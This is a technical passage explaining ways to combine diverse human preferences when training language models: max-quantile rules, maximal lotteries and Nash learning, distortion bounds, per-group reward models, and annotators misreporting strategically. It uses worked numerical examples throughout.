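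For a single prompt with three drafts, the possible policies form a triangle with A, B and C at the corners. Always writing B ranks above 43% of these policies for the first group and above 50% for the second. The max-quantile rule selects the policy whose lowest rank across the groups is highest. Here that policy writes A about 48% of the time and C about 52%, and both groups prefer it to 53% of all policies. The researchers proved that, however many people there are, some policy always ranks above at least 1/e (about 37%) of all policies for everyone. Another of their rules lets every x% of the population veto x% of the policies.

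Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can visit only one of five warehouses at a time. In one test, each of five people cared about a different warehouse, and their penalties for an incident were on very different scales. The rule that maximised the sum of rewards almost ignored one person. The Gini index, which measures inequality and is zero when everyone does equally well, was 0.44 under that rule, 0.29 under max-min, and about 0.02 under the max-quantile rule and Borda. The researchers calculated the index after rescaling everyone's results to run from 0 to 1, which favours rules that ignore scale. If the person with the largest penalties really did have the most to lose, it might have been right to favour them.

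Some of these rules are hard to compute exactly. For example, finding a policy that is the favourite of as many people as possible is intractable in general, even approximately. The warehouse problem has 243 states and six actions, whereas a language model can write an effectively unlimited number of responses. A developer could apply the idea to a short list of candidates, but the volumes, and so the ranks, would depend on which candidates it included.

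### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for choosing among responses such that, on average, annotators prefer a response drawn from it at least half the time over one drawn from any other set of probabilities. If one response beats every other by majority, the lottery always selects it. Otherwise, it selects among several responses at random. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 55% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 65% of the time. The maximal lottery then selects A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2, and C with probability 1/6. Against responses drawn from this lottery, A, B and C each win half their comparisons.

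Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) applies the same idea to language models. It has no reward model that scores single responses. A preference model reads two responses and predicts the share of people who would choose the first, and training looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi') - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

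According to Halpern and colleagues, in practice the policy learns by self-play, competing against responses written by its earlier versions.

The lottery depends only on pairwise win rates, so it does not change when developers sample some responses more often than others or add an exact copy of a response. Halpern and colleagues warn that a near-copy can still change it, however close the copy is to the original.

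Maximal lotteries don't protect minorities. They randomize among responses only when no response beats all the others, so a 51% majority gets the same result as a unanimous one. In the eulogy example at η = 1, C wins 51.1% of its comparisons with A and 51.4% of those with B, so a model trained by Nash learning without a KL penalty always writes C. At η = 10 it always writes A, which the second group values at zero. The pooled fit also selects C at η = 1 and A at η = 10.

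### Limits on the loss of average utility

Gölz and colleagues compare these methods by their distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to what a method achieves, for utilities between 0 and 1 and a shared η. The distortion of Nash learning is at most

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}} = \Big(\frac{1}{2}+o(1)\Big)\,\eta,$$

where o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as η grows. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee less. Without a KL limit, the pooled fit's distortion is at most the square of the same expression, and for large η it is at least (1 − o(1))η, about twice the figure for Nash learning.

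| η | Nash learning | Upper bound for the pooled fit, no KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

At η = 4.6, a person would choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time. Gölz and colleagues consider 2.34 quite reasonable for a worst case.

The proof for Nash learning is short. Within the range of possible utilities, the logistic curve lies between straight lines with slopes L = 1/4 and ℓ = [σ(η) − 1/2]/η, measured per unit of ηu. Write U(π) for the average utility of a policy π. For any two policies, this gives

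$$P(\pi\succ\pi') - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \eta\,\big[L\,U(\pi) - \ell\,U(\pi')\big].$$

The policy from Nash learning wins at least half its comparisons with every permitted opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. The left side is therefore at least zero, so the best average utility is at most L/ℓ times what Nash learning achieves, which gives Nash learning a bound of L/ℓ. The proof for the pooled fit uses the inequality twice, so its bound is (L/ℓ)².

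An example with η = 10 shows why no method can do better. Suppose 4.8% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 95.2% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. Every win rate is then 50%, so the special response can't be identified from the comparisons, even though its average utility is five times that of any other.

The pooled fit can do much worse under a KL limit. Consider three responses, X, Y and Z, again with η = 10. Nearly everyone values them at 0.1, 0 and 1, but 0.03% of people value them at 0, 1 and 0. Suppose Z is 10,000 times as common in the comparisons as X or Y. The fit then depends mostly on how often X and Y beat Z. Because of the minority, Y beats Z 0.035% of the time and X beats Z 0.027% of the time, so the pooled fit ranks Y above X, although X wins 73% of their direct comparisons.

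With no KL limit this would be harmless, because the policy would write Z. But suppose the starting model writes X and Y equally often and almost never writes Z, and the KL limit keeps Z rare. The policy then moves to Y, which has an average utility of 0.0003, instead of X, which has 0.1. Cases like this produce the exponential growth in distortion mentioned earlier. If developers don't draw the two responses in each pair independently, the distortion can be unlimited. The bound for Nash learning still holds in both situations.

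These results are a good reason to check whether the comparisons cover the responses the model will choose between. They don't show that Nash learning gives higher average utility on a typical population. In the eulogy example at η = 10, both methods choose A, and the ratio is only 1.12. The exponential result requires a huge mismatch between the data and the starting model. Developers often sample the comparisons from the starting model itself, and Gölz and colleagues leave open the pooled fit's exact distortion in that case.

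A ratio can also make a small loss look large. In the example with the special response, the fivefold difference is between average utilities of 0.048 and 0.0095. Adding 0.5 to all the utilities would leave the loss unchanged but reduce the ratio from 5 to less than 1.1. Distortion therefore depends on where zero utility is set, as the Nash product does. It also measures only average utility, so a method with low distortion can leave the same people badly off on every prompt.

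### Keeping several reward models

Developers can postpone choosing a rule by keeping a separate reward model for each group, or a small set of models whose votes match the split among annotators. Halpern and colleagues list several ways to use such a set. The system can show several responses, combine them into a consensus statement, follow the model that best matches the user's stated preferences, or pick a model at random for each request.

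In the eulogy example, if users see both A and C and choose for themselves, everyone gets a utility of 1. If the system picks a group's model at random, with chances of 55% and 45%, the first group gets 0.685 on average and the second 0.45. The overall average is 0.58, less than C's 0.615. A consensus statement would probably resemble B.

Letting users choose is clearly best when an answer affects only the person who reads it. But it can't determine what a model should write in a leaflet for everyone, or whether it should help one person harm another. Halpern and colleagues also report a concern that personalised models may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

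### Strategic answers

People who know the rule may answer strategically. Suppose the developer ranks the eulogies by Borda score and everyone chooses consistently, so A leads with 55%, ahead of B with 50% and C with 45%. The second group's true order is C, B, A. If all its members claim to prefer B to C, B wins every comparison with C and its score rises to 72.5%. That puts B first, and the second group gets 0.5 instead of 0. Just over 10% of all annotators, fewer than a quarter of the group, would need to misreport their preference for B to come first.

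The first group can respond by claiming to rank the drafts A, C, B. If both groups misreport, A wins again. But if only the first group misreports, C wins with 72.5%, the worst result for that group. Each group therefore has to guess what the other will do, and the labels no longer show which drafts people actually prefer.

This particular attempt would fail under majority contests, because A beats both of the other drafts whatever the second group claims. A similar one would work under max-min. B wins with the original utilities, but the second group could act as if B were worth only 0.2 to it, and max-min would then choose C. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that with three or more possible winners, people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under any rule that doesn't involve chance, unless one person dictates the result.

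*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a definition for preference data. Write D_i for the labels annotator i gives when answering honestly, D̃_i for the labels the same person gives when pretending to have other tastes, and V_i for the value of the trained policy to that person. A method is strategyproof if, whatever labels the others give,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_i(\pi \text{ trained on } D_i \text{ and the other labels})\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[V_i(\pi \text{ trained on } \tilde D_i \text{ and the other labels})\big].$$

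The definition of strategyproofness covers people who decide in advance to answer as though they had different tastes, but not people who look at their honest labels and then flip a few. A weaker version, ε-strategyproofness, allows a small gain from misreporting.

A strategyproof rule, under which no annotator can gain by lying, usually gives lower average utility. Picking one annotator at random and writing that person's favourite response is strategyproof, because an annotator's claims matter only if they are picked, and lying would then get them a response they like less. But suppose one of ten annotators values a response at 1, and each of the other nine values only their own favourite, at 0.01. Always writing the first person's response gives a total utility of 1, while the random draw gives 0.109 on average. A strategyproof rule has to ignore some information about how strongly people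 prefer each response, even though it would help identify the better one, because people could otherwise exaggerate their preferences. Zhong and colleagues report that Kleine Buening and his co-authors studied this trade-off in 2025 and found that several methods for combining groups are not strategyproof, including the cautious welfare method that Zhong and colleagues had proposed.
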